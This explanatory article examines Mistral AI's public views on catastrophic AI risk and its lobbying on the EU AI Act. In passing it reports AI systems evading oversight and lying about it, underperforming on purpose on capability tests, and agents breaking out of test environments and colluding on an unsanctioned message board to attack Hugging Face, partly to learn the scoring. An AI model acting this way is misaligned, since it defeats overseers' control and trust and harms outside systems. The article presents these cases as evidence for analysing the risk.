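# Mistral AI's stance on catastrophic AI risk and its safety practices

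## The company and the dispute over catastrophic risk

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, had worked at Google's DeepMind, and the other two had been researchers at Meta. In an AFP profile published by Fortune (2025), Mensch said the company's ambition was to be at the cutting edge over the next ten years. This matters for safety because many of the rules and promises about catastrophic risk apply only to the most capable models.

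Mistral sells to companies and governments. Its home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, offers models that customers can adapt and run on their own machines, and lists NATO and more than 20 national government entities among the bodies that "trust" it. Staley (2026) notes in *What is Mistral AI?* that the company is known mainly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Mistral keeps the weights of some other models private and sells access to those models. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) presented an open release in late October 2026 as a way for companies to gain more control over their cybersecurity.

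### Catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

The argument about Mistral involves both catastrophic and existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. For example, a small group might use a model's help to make and release a pathogen that killed many thousands of people, though humanity would survive. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For example, AI systems might copy themselves between data centres and defeat every attempt to shut them down, so that people could never regain control.

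Systemic risk is a legal term from the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act applies it to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. According to the annotated text of the law hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, the risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come either from the models' reach or from real or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread from the model to everything built on it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

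The legal category of "systemic risk" includes some harms that are not catastrophic. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page, which reproduces an explanatory passage from the head of the Act, mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but also damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. A very widely used model that gave voters false information before an election could therefore pose a systemic risk without killing anyone. The passage also links the size of the risk to how a developer releases a model and whether users can remove its guardrails, which both matter a good deal for a company that publishes weights. Some researchers use "systemic risk" to mean other things, such as job losses or people's growing reliance on AI, but Mistral's duties under the Act depend on the legal meaning.

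### The routes to catastrophe, and who believes in them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. Three of the dangers it covers come up in almost every discussion of AI catastrophe.

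One risk is that AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Models can already provide expert-level details about pathogens and laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers put extra safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop a biological weapon. Novices would still face physical obstacles to making one. How much those obstacles hold them back remains hard to judge, and informed people disagree mainly about this.

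Large cyberattacks are easier to study, since attackers already use AI. In one competition, an AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. A catastrophic cyberattack would be one on something like a power grid. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more, because a tool that helps criminals find flaws can also help engineers find and repair them.

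The remaining danger is loss of control over AI agents, which are systems that act for themselves, running code or using websites with little human supervision. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. The systems would need to be able to plan over long periods and evade oversight, and to be deployed where they could do damage. They would also need a tendency to use their abilities against people's wishes, either because someone told them to or because training gave them the wrong goals. Some of these behaviors have appeared in laboratory experiments. When researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on tests of their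 abilities when they were given information that a high score would restrict their deployment.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they examined could not yet cause a real loss of control. However, their evidence predates December 2025, and they reported that the length of task agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Any statement in the review about what agents cannot do may therefore be out of date.

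Among people who take catastrophic risk seriously, more worry about CBRN weapons and cyberattacks than about loss of control, but official bodies include loss of control too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice tells developers of the most capable models always to assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Experts disagree about extinction. Some find it plausible, while others reply that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring the systems will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. The monitoring argument is weaker for a model that people have downloaded, since nobody except the user may be watching. Mensch is one of the sceptics. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reports that the dangers he stressed in a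 January 2026 talk were dependence on foreign technology, AI's influence over what people think and its military uses.

Part of the dispute is about timing. Early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive proof may mean acting after the harm is done. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A person can therefore accept every danger described above and still oppose a particular law, so opposition to a law is weak evidence that someone dismisses the danger.

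### Open weights, refusals and safety frameworks

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can log requests, block some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. Bengio and colleagues also see benefits in open weights for research and for businesses, particularly those with few resources. To count as fully open source, a model generally also needs published code and training data, and the freedom to use everything for any purpose.

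For example, the review's material on cyberattacks describes experimental malware, found by security researchers, that contacted a hosted AI service as it ran and had the service write code to get past antivirus software. The provider could disrupt the malware by suspending the attacker's account. Putting a model inside the malware would remove that weakness, but in 2025 models were still too large for this to be practical. Much of what the public knows about criminals and state-linked groups using AI also comes from developers that monitored their own services, which they cannot do when a model runs on someone else's computer.

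How dangerous a release is depends on its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. A release adds little if equally capable weights are already online, but it may add a lot if the new model is the strongest that anyone can download.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testers measure the result as a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines to carry out. This rate does not measure what a model is capable of. A model that declines to explain a nerve agent may be able to explain it accurately, and one that complies may give useless instructions. A higher rate is not always better, since a model that refuses every question about hacking cannot help the people who defend networks. Red teaming is a more thorough test, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output or behaviour.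 They may reword a request or break it into innocent-looking steps, and Bengio and colleagues report that such tricks still sometimes work. For open-weight models, the results describe the model as its developer published it, but a user can remove the refusals by training it further.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for, what level of risk is unacceptable and what it does before that level is reached. For example, if tests show that a model could guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon, the developer withholds it until certain safeguards are in place. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a framework under the EU code must define tiers of risk and justify where the company draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It must also describe the safeguards required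 at each tier, estimate when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and explain who in the company is responsible for what. Setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to change them when a finished model is ready for release and customers want it.

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. A framework can still be vague, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone follows it.

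### What each kind of evidence can show

Public statements by Mistral's leaders are the easiest evidence to find and among the hardest to interpret, because they may reflect belief, commercial interest or both. A founder who sincerely thinks human extinction from AI is far-fetched would give much the same interviews as one who sells downloadable models and fears restrictions on them. Lobbying adds some evidence because it shows which rules a company will spend effort to change, but it too could reflect either motive.

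Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the EU code of 2025, both voluntary, and outsiders can check the company's conduct against each text. But they have to rely on documents, which show only what a company discloses. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes little can therefore look the same from outside as one that hardly tests at all. Ratings by outside groups are mostly based on public information, so a low grade may reflect either little testing or little disclosure, and a high one may partly reflect good writing. A failure to publish is still informative when a company has promised to do so.

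A decision to release a powerful model's weights is another kind of evidence, because it shows what the company did when caution would have meant giving something up. The release also cannot be undone. To judge the decision fairly, readers need to know what the company had tested beforehand and what comparable models people could already download.

Outside tests give the most direct evidence about the models. Each test shows how a particular version responds to a particular list of requests, with or without the filters that a customer might add. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. One advantage of open weights is that researchers can download a Mistral model, examine it and publish what they find without the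 company's permission.

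## What Mistral's leaders say about catastrophic risk

Arthur Mensch has spoken publicly about the dangers of AI since Mistral's first year. He compares belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of cognitive work, to religion, and he calls extreme risks science fiction. He accuses the American companies that warn of these risks of trying to protect their market position, and since September 2026 he has also accused them of negligence. He does take several dangers seriously, including AI's influence on voters. These statements come from Mensch or the company, so they don't show what Lample and Lacroix believe.

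### The statements, from 2023 to October 2026

At the Sifted Summit, a start-up conference, in autumn 2023, Mensch described Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", and pointed out that people can use a programming language to make malware too. This comparison puts the responsibility for harm mainly on the user. The news site Sifted reported that Mistral's first model, then weeks old, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to give. Mensch said this "was not a mistake".

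In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, from early 2024, the investor Elad Gil asked Mensch how to think about AI regulation. Mensch replied that people were merging separate conversations. He called existential risk "ill defined", with "little scientific evidence" behind it, and said the idea that language models could help someone make a bioweapon was also "lacking evidence". He wanted developers to concentrate on controlling their models' output, handling biases and building products that customers can evaluate. He was concerned about deepfakes and imitated voices, but said Mistral had avoided them by sticking to text, because generating text "is never an enabler of very harmful behavior".

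"The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," Mensch told the New York Times in an April 2024 interview. "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI" (quoted in Hogg (2025), *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, first published by Fortune on 12 April 2024).

Mensch made the "science fiction" remark on 20 February 2026, in an interview with Le Monde and the radio station France Inter at an AI summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had just suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had published a long essay on the risks of advanced AI, including its use to create biological weapons. "Those extreme risks are still science fiction," Mensch said in Le Monde's report, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.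 He called the speeches about them "largely diversions, very deliberately crafted".

In June 2026 Mensch questioned his rivals' motives for seeking regulation. Franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported on 10 June that he saw OpenAI and Anthropic's calls for regulation simply as a way to stop competitors from catching up. He called it "marketing de la peur", the marketing of fear, which would "solidify monopolies". Two days earlier he had been due to debate systemic risk with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who expects AI to outsmart people and fears the result. The French foreign-policy institute Ifri hosted the event and asked in its announcement, *AI and Systemic Risks*, how the world could anticipate and reduce such risks.

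Mistral made the same charge in its own name that September, after Amodei published another essay urging advanced developers to improve their models more slowly. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) carried the company's response on 15 September. Three days later, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, Reuters, 2026) gave an English version: "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position." Mistral added that the risks had already been clear for months.

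On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". In the same report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), CNBC said that Mistral has no plans to slow its development of advanced models.

Mensch returned to France Inter on 8 October, two days after Mistral launched a new model, Large 4. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that he played down apocalyptic risks and said Mistral was only a few months ("qu'à quelques mois") from catching up with the American leaders. A week later, in a LinkedIn essay, he called leaving the most advanced models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake", and on 20 October he told a talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it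 stopped building them (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Both statements concern economic dependence, which has become Mensch's main theme.

These statements contain four different arguments. They vary in strength, and a person could accept one while rejecting the others.

### AGI as an article of faith

Mensch seems to argue that people who predict AGI are predicting something like a god, and that belief in either rests on faith. By this reasoning, a person who asks for evidence should reject both, along with any warning that depends on AGI arriving.

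The comparison works only if AGI has to be godlike. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, defines it more modestly in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, as AI that does at least as well as a human expert on basically any cognitive task. This definition depends on what problems a machine can solve, which researchers can measure, and not on whether it is conscious or has "true" intelligence. Bengio points out that scores on tests of language, vision and mathematics had been rising for years, and he sees no scientific reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible. He concludes that only personal belief, rather than science, could rule AGI out, whereas Mensch had accused the other side of relying on faith.

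Mensch's forecasts also make the disagreement look smaller than his slogan does. Gil asked him when models would beat people at most white-collar tasks, and Mensch answered that they already did at a few and that "in three years this is going to look very different". He told the New York Times that workers would have to retrain within about two years. At École Polytechnique in January 2026, he said his generation of engineers had built systems that did the engineers' own work, including thinking, "better and better". He then listed what nobody yet knew how to build, such as systems that understand people or interact with the physical world. So Mensch expects machines to take over much cognitive work but doubts they will take over all of it.

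That doubt may be correct, and confident predictions of AGI have failed before. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and no such system had appeared by then, though a missed date is evidence only about timing. Bengio also argues that AI could become dangerous before it matches people at everything. A system as good as the best AI researchers would be enough, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and use them to build stronger systems within months. It is uncertain how much this would speed up research, since experiments also need computing power and time.

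The argument also does not apply to many catastrophic risks. A model could help someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid without being an AGI. At most, Mensch's scepticism counts against scenarios in which AI systems permanently escape human control.

### Extreme scenarios as science fiction

A different argument in the February 2026 interview is that talk of extinction takes limited public attention away from a real problem, which is that AI can already influence how people vote. The interviewee considers the extinction scenarios fiction because nobody has seen an AI system threaten humanity.

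Nobody could have seen human extinction, so the fact that it hasn't happened doesn't settle how likely it is. Bengio puts the burden of proof on people who say there is nothing to worry about, because so much is at stake. Critics often compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. If a loss is treated as infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, and the same reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster.

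Bengio answers that estimates of the risk from AI are not vanishingly small. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. The argument also holds for a finite loss. If the survey was a hundred times too pessimistic and the true chance is 0.05%, the expected loss among about eight billion people would still be four million lives.

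The 5% figure is the weak part of this reply. It averages the intuitions of people who have never had to forecast anything similar, and Bengio concedes that nobody has a quantitative model that would give a better number. He trusts such surveys about as much as he trusts economists' long-range forecasts, and thinks policy should not rest on them alone. Mensch's 2024 complaint that the risk is "ill defined" therefore has some merit, and is a good reason to doubt any precise probability, including one close to zero.

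On whether catastrophic risk draws attention away from other harms, Bengio notes that nobody asks people to stop discussing climate change for fear of neglecting child labour. He also expects both camps to want public oversight of the companies. Their concerns overlap on the manipulation of opinion, which Bengio raises as a danger, citing an experiment in which GPT-4 persuaded people better than other humans did when it had information from their Facebook pages. The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation alongside loss of control.

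It is not entirely clear which risks Mensch was dismissing in New Delhi. Le Monde describes "existential" and "catastrophic" dangers together, as scenarios in which advanced AI could wipe out humanity. If he meant only those scenarios, he was not addressing an attack that killed many thousands of people but left most of humanity alive. But he was responding in part to Amodei's essay, which covered biological weapons. His earlier view that evidence on bioweapons was lacking is also weaker now. The test results that led several developers to add safeguards in 2025 fall far short of proving that a novice could make a weapon, but they are a kind of evidence that did not exist when Mensch spoke to Gil.

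### Warnings that serve the companies giving them

Mensch argues that the leading AI companies warn about catastrophic risk in order to stay ahead. He reasons that safety rules cost a rich company less, relative to its size, than they cost a challenger, that a slowdown helps whoever is ahead, and that the companies asking for both are the ones in the lead.

Amodei's September proposals give some grounds for the suspicion. According to Loeve and colleagues, he wanted leading developers to agree on safety standards among themselves and to be exempt from competition law so that they could develop safety measures together. Independent evaluators, permanently based inside the companies, would monitor compliance. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called this "regulatory capture", since a handful of companies would decide what counts as dangerous and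 choose their own inspectors. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could "clearly see their self-interest". Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI start-up, objected to "arbitrary thresholds" that would hold back newcomers.

These are good objections to the proposal, but they do not show that the danger behind it is imaginary. A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim with people who lack that motive. Several people who do not obviously gain from an American company keeping its lead have the same worry. Hinton no longer works for Google. Bengio wants governments to regulate the leading companies and does not trust those companies to police themselves. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives".

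Not all critics of the slowdown reject its safety measures. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, wrote that it was time to accelerate but endorsed the proposal for independent evaluators.

*'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that on 28 September, the day before Mensch's CNBC interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. This is some evidence against the view that AI companies are marketing fear, because cancelling a launch is expensive, although it may also earn a company a reputation for caution.

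Mistral's September statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a diversion. If the risks had been clear for months, as the company said, then the risks its rivals described were real, and Mistral was objecting to the timing of their warnings and the rules they proposed. That objection is easier to defend than the one Mensch made in New Delhi.

### Careless firms and the case against slowing down

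By the time of the CNBC interview, real incidents had occurred, and Mensch used them to criticize his competitors. He said that an AI agent with many tools will sometimes act in ways its operator did not foresee, but that good monitoring can contain it. He argued that his rivals had failed to contain their agents and should take more care, and that careful companies have no reason to slow down.

The incidents involved both companies he usually criticises. In July 2026 Anthropic described three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems. In September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission.

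In a much larger incident, also in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

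"Negligence" is therefore a reasonable description of what Mensch was talking about, and a state government now makes much the same accusation in court. But negligence explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them went on to attack another company's systems. A company can be careless and also have a dangerous model, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

The step from carelessness to "no slowdown" is even weaker. If competent, well-funded companies skip precautions because they are racing each other, slowing the race would be one way to get more care. Bengio similarly argues that when safety and profit conflict and the risk is uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. That would apply to Mistral as much as to OpenAI.

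Mensch's conclusion would follow if monitoring worked reliably. Monitoring would have to pick out a harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones, quickly enough for someone to intervene, and keep doing so as the agents improved. He told CNBC that Mistral gives the businesses it works with "those kind of monitoring systems", but offered no evidence of how well they perform.

### The best rejoinder open to Mistral

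Mistral could stop using the phrase "science fiction" and still oppose a slowdown. It could accept that an AI catastrophe is possible but argue that concentrated control over AI is the more immediate danger, and that a pause led by today's market leaders would make that danger worse.

An event in June 2026 supports this view. The US government, citing national security, issued a directive that led Anthropic to cut off users outside the United States from two of its models without notice. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treated the episode as proof of how dependent Europe had become. The harm to a hospital or ministry that had built its work on those models is clear without any theory about future machines. A slowdown that kept the same companies ahead would have prolonged the dependence, with no guarantee that they would use the extra time well. Someone would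 also still have to fix badly isolated test environments, whatever the pace of development.

Bengio accepts part of this case. He expects that only a few organisations will be able to afford the most advanced models, and that this will give them "immense power". In 2024 he thought that publishing models openly was plausibly doing more good than harm for safety, because it let academics study them, but he doubted that this would stay true as models improved. To address the concentration of power, he proposes forcing the companies to share control with outside stakeholders and accept public scrutiny.

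Mistral can also argue that its models add little risk because it is behind its competitors, and that a general slowdown would hurt Europe while improving safety very little. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told Reuters that the whole debate was "irrelevant" for European firms until they had caught up. Mensch acknowledged the gap in June, writing, "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," according to The Next Web.

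By his own account, though, this defence will soon stop applying. He told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would close the gap "very significantly", and in October he spoke of a few months. If he is right, Mistral will soon face the decisions that he accuses its rivals of getting wrong.

This reply is most persuasive against a slowdown that the leading companies design for themselves. It is much weaker against a law that a parliament writes for every developer, including the leading ones, which is closer to what Bengio wants. Because Mistral offers careful engineering as the alternative to slowing down, it also needs to show that its own engineering is careful.

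### The dangers Mensch accepts

Mensch's public warnings are mostly about who controls AI and what they could do with it. In New Delhi he named "massive influence on how people think and how they vote" as the real risk of the near future, and said that the same people who talked about extreme risks owned the tools capable of it. He had already described AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok as potential "thought control instruments". At École Polytechnique he said that these systems had ten times the influence of social networks, because everybody empathises with them and future generations will get even more of their information through them. He did not say how he arrived at the figure. He added that if two entities came to own the portals through which people get information, their power over thought would be incompatible with democracy.

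This is a change from early 2024, when he played down misinformation. He told Gil that the limit on misinformation is how widely people can spread it, because producing it is already easy. The two views are compatible if an assistant with hundreds of millions of users is itself a way to spread ideas. Still, he now worries far more about the persuasive power of text than he did when he said that text never enables very harmful behaviour.

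He spoke about concentrated control in his speech to the same summit, the day before the Le Monde interview. "We are at risk today," he told delegates, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?*, and he described a world in which three or four enormous companies own both AI production and access to information. Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reports that he urged countries to own and control their AI systems. Much of this would count as systemic risk under the AI Act. He has also described AI as a dual-use technology that can give drones and other weapons more autonomy and make the battlefield more lethal.

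Mensch's position on cyberattacks has changed considerably. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* describes his testimony on 12 May 2026 to a National Assembly inquiry into digital sovereignty. He told the inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* adds that he claimed Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for this ability. He was arguing that the French army did not need an American supplier, but his claim also implies that Mistral makes models with serious offensive uses.

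He also told CNBC that agents "can go and do things that you do not expect." Taken alone, this is compatible with calling extreme risks science fiction, because an agent can do something unexpected, such as deleting the wrong files, without posing any risk of human extinction. His wording in February also left room for change. He said the extreme risks were "still" science fiction and limited his ranking of dangers to "the near future".

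The two positions are harder to reconcile given that a loss of control requires the ability to evade oversight, a tendency to act against people's wishes and a setting in which to do damage. Mensch grants that agents act in unexpected ways, which is at least the beginning of such a tendency. His company supplies the setting by connecting agents to the systems of banks, manufacturers and governments. He also expects the ability to grow, and said on France Inter that Large 4 could run "for hours and hours". His picture differs from the one he dismisses only in his confidence that monitoring will keep up. That confidence may be justified, but it is a prediction about engineering, and calling the alternative science fiction doesn't support it.

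### Commercial interest on both sides

Each danger that Mensch accepts is also a reason to buy from Mistral. Customers who fear American control of AI can choose a European supplier, and those who fear unpredictable agents can use Mistral's monitoring. In July 2026 he warned businesses that the providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026) observed in *Mistral CEO* that "the pitch ends at Mistral's door". After the American directive in June, Mensch thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position. The dangers he rejects are the ones people cite when arguing for restricting powerful models or keeping their weights private. Hogg had already suggested in 2024 that Mensch's wish for light regulation in Europe might partly explain why he dismissed the more worrying possibilities.

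A slowdown would badly hurt a company in Mistral's position. It raised €3 billion in September 2026, in a round led by the chip maker Samsung that valued the company at €21 billion, and it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

Mistral's American rivals have interests of their own, as Mensch and others have pointed out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of advisers on science and technology, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Bengio, in turn, observes that people who oppose regulation often have a financial stake in moving fast. Both may well be right, in which case looking at motives gives an outsider no reason to believe one side over the other.

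Mensch's statements reliably show what Mistral wants customers and governments to think. They also show that his position has shifted. In 2024 he doubted that text models could do serious harm, but in 2026 he told French legislators that such models can orchestrate cyberattacks. His statements do not show how likely he privately thinks a catastrophe is, or what Mistral tests before it releases a model. When he describes what the company does, outsiders can at least ask to see it. For example, he told CNBC that Mistral gives its customers monitoring systems.

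## How Mistral lobbied on the EU AI Act

In 2023, EU lawmakers finishing the AI Act disagreed about how to regulate foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. The European Commission had drafted the Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT came out in 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put obligations on the developers of the models as well. Mistral, then about two months old, opposed these obligations.

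The dispute mattered for catastrophic risk. A model could help someone make a weapon even though nobody sells it for that purpose, and a law that covered only intended uses would have done little to address that risk.

### Regulating the model or its uses

Mensch made Mistral's case in a November 2023 statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2023), writing that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He repeated his comparison with a programming language, this time C, and added that governments deal with malware by banning it and strengthening networks. He saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that called for a different approach. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he had already said in October that the developers who build applications should make them safe, not the start-ups that supply the models.

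There is a sensible case for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves. A company that builds a medical chatbot knows who will use it and what could go wrong, while the model's developer usually doesn't. Rules on the model also apply to all its harmless uses. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, made the same argument under oath in May 2026. He was testifying before the National Assembly inquiry that had heard Mensch the day before. He said that no regulation covers hammers, but the law forbids hitting someone with one. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where you are going to strike, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). She was referring to online platforms' algorithms, but her reply fits AI agents even better.

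O complained mainly that the Act regulates "power". He objected that models trained with more than a certain amount of computation face extra duties, whether they help the national weather service study clouds or recommend cat videos. He said he would accept very strong obligations on risky applications, or on companies with very many users. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. His weather example is less convincing, because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and a model that can only forecast clouds is not general-purpose. O also told the inquiry that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission.

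The case for regulating models is that some dangers come from a model's capabilities, whatever product contains it. Suppose a ten-person firm builds a customer-service assistant on a model that can also explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. The firm probably wouldn't think to test for that, and it would have no biologists to run the test and no way to retrain the model if the result was bad. At best it could filter its own assistant's answers, which wouldn't affect other products built on the same model. The model's developer can run the test once and fix the problem for every product.

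Open weights widen this gap. Someone who wants to misuse an open model can download it and run it directly, so there may be no application developer for the law to hold responsible. The ban on the attack itself still applies, but it works mainly by punishing people afterwards.

Two non-profits made related points during the talks. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* disputed the claim that the law never regulates other products at this level, noting that OpenAI charges for access to its models, which makes them products in their own right. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called it "a gross mistake" to leave the foundations of the AI industry without binding rules.

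Mensch's comparison with C also has a weakness, because a language model may teach an attacker how to break into a network, which a programming language does not do. Mensch testified in May 2026 that Mistral's models could find the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing in the models' behaviour sets them apart from a programming language.

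Mistral also argued that rules cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had five people working on compliance, which was manageable for a company of its size but would frighten somebody starting out. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) also records that Mistral had 1,000 employees, so the compliance team was 0.5% of its staff. The team handled data protection and copyright as well as the AI Act. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1% of development costs for a model somewhat smaller than GPT-4, and concluded that Mistral could and should pay it.

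The cost argument fits firms much smaller than Mistral better, but those firms rarely train models big enough to face the heaviest duties. Chatelain asked O which articles of the Act caused problems and which rules affected AI companies with ten or fewer employees, and O could not say.

### The campaign of 2023

Mistral's founders joined the public campaign within weeks of starting the company. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of about 150 European companies signed an open letter against the Parliament's version of the Act. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) names Mensch, Lample and Lacroix among the signatories. The signatories accepted that developers should take due care and label AI content, but they thought writing this into law was bureaucratic. They wanted a body of experts that could adapt the rules as the technology changed.

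O was one of the letter's three initiators, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. That summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put him in charge of EU relations. By then its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next.

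By November the negotiators had made some progress on a tiered system, with stricter requirements for more powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy objected, and in a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as Reuters reported in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Despite the word "mandatory", the commitments would bind only the companies that signed up to them, and there would be no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned on 27 November that the three countries' U-turn could endanger the whole Act. By then the Commission had offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

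### Documented and inferred influence

The public record shows that Mistral had access to senior officials and that France ended up with a position close to Mistral's, but not that one caused the other.

Several people thought Mistral had influenced the French government's position on the AI Act. In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly said, "We know that Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position" (quoted in English by PYMNTS). According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, O played a key role in turning the government against rules for foundation models. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, rejected the accusation, as Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports.

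Polu's remark is the closest to direct evidence, but he was describing the effect of his own advice, and he worked for a different company. The French government also had its own reason to protect a promising national champion. Germany had received similar advice from Aleph Alpha, a German developer whose executives met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023. In the joint paper, the three governments wanted small providers as well as large ones to make commitments, because an exemption might lead customers to trust the small ones less. This position fits poorly with the idea that Mistral dictated the paper.

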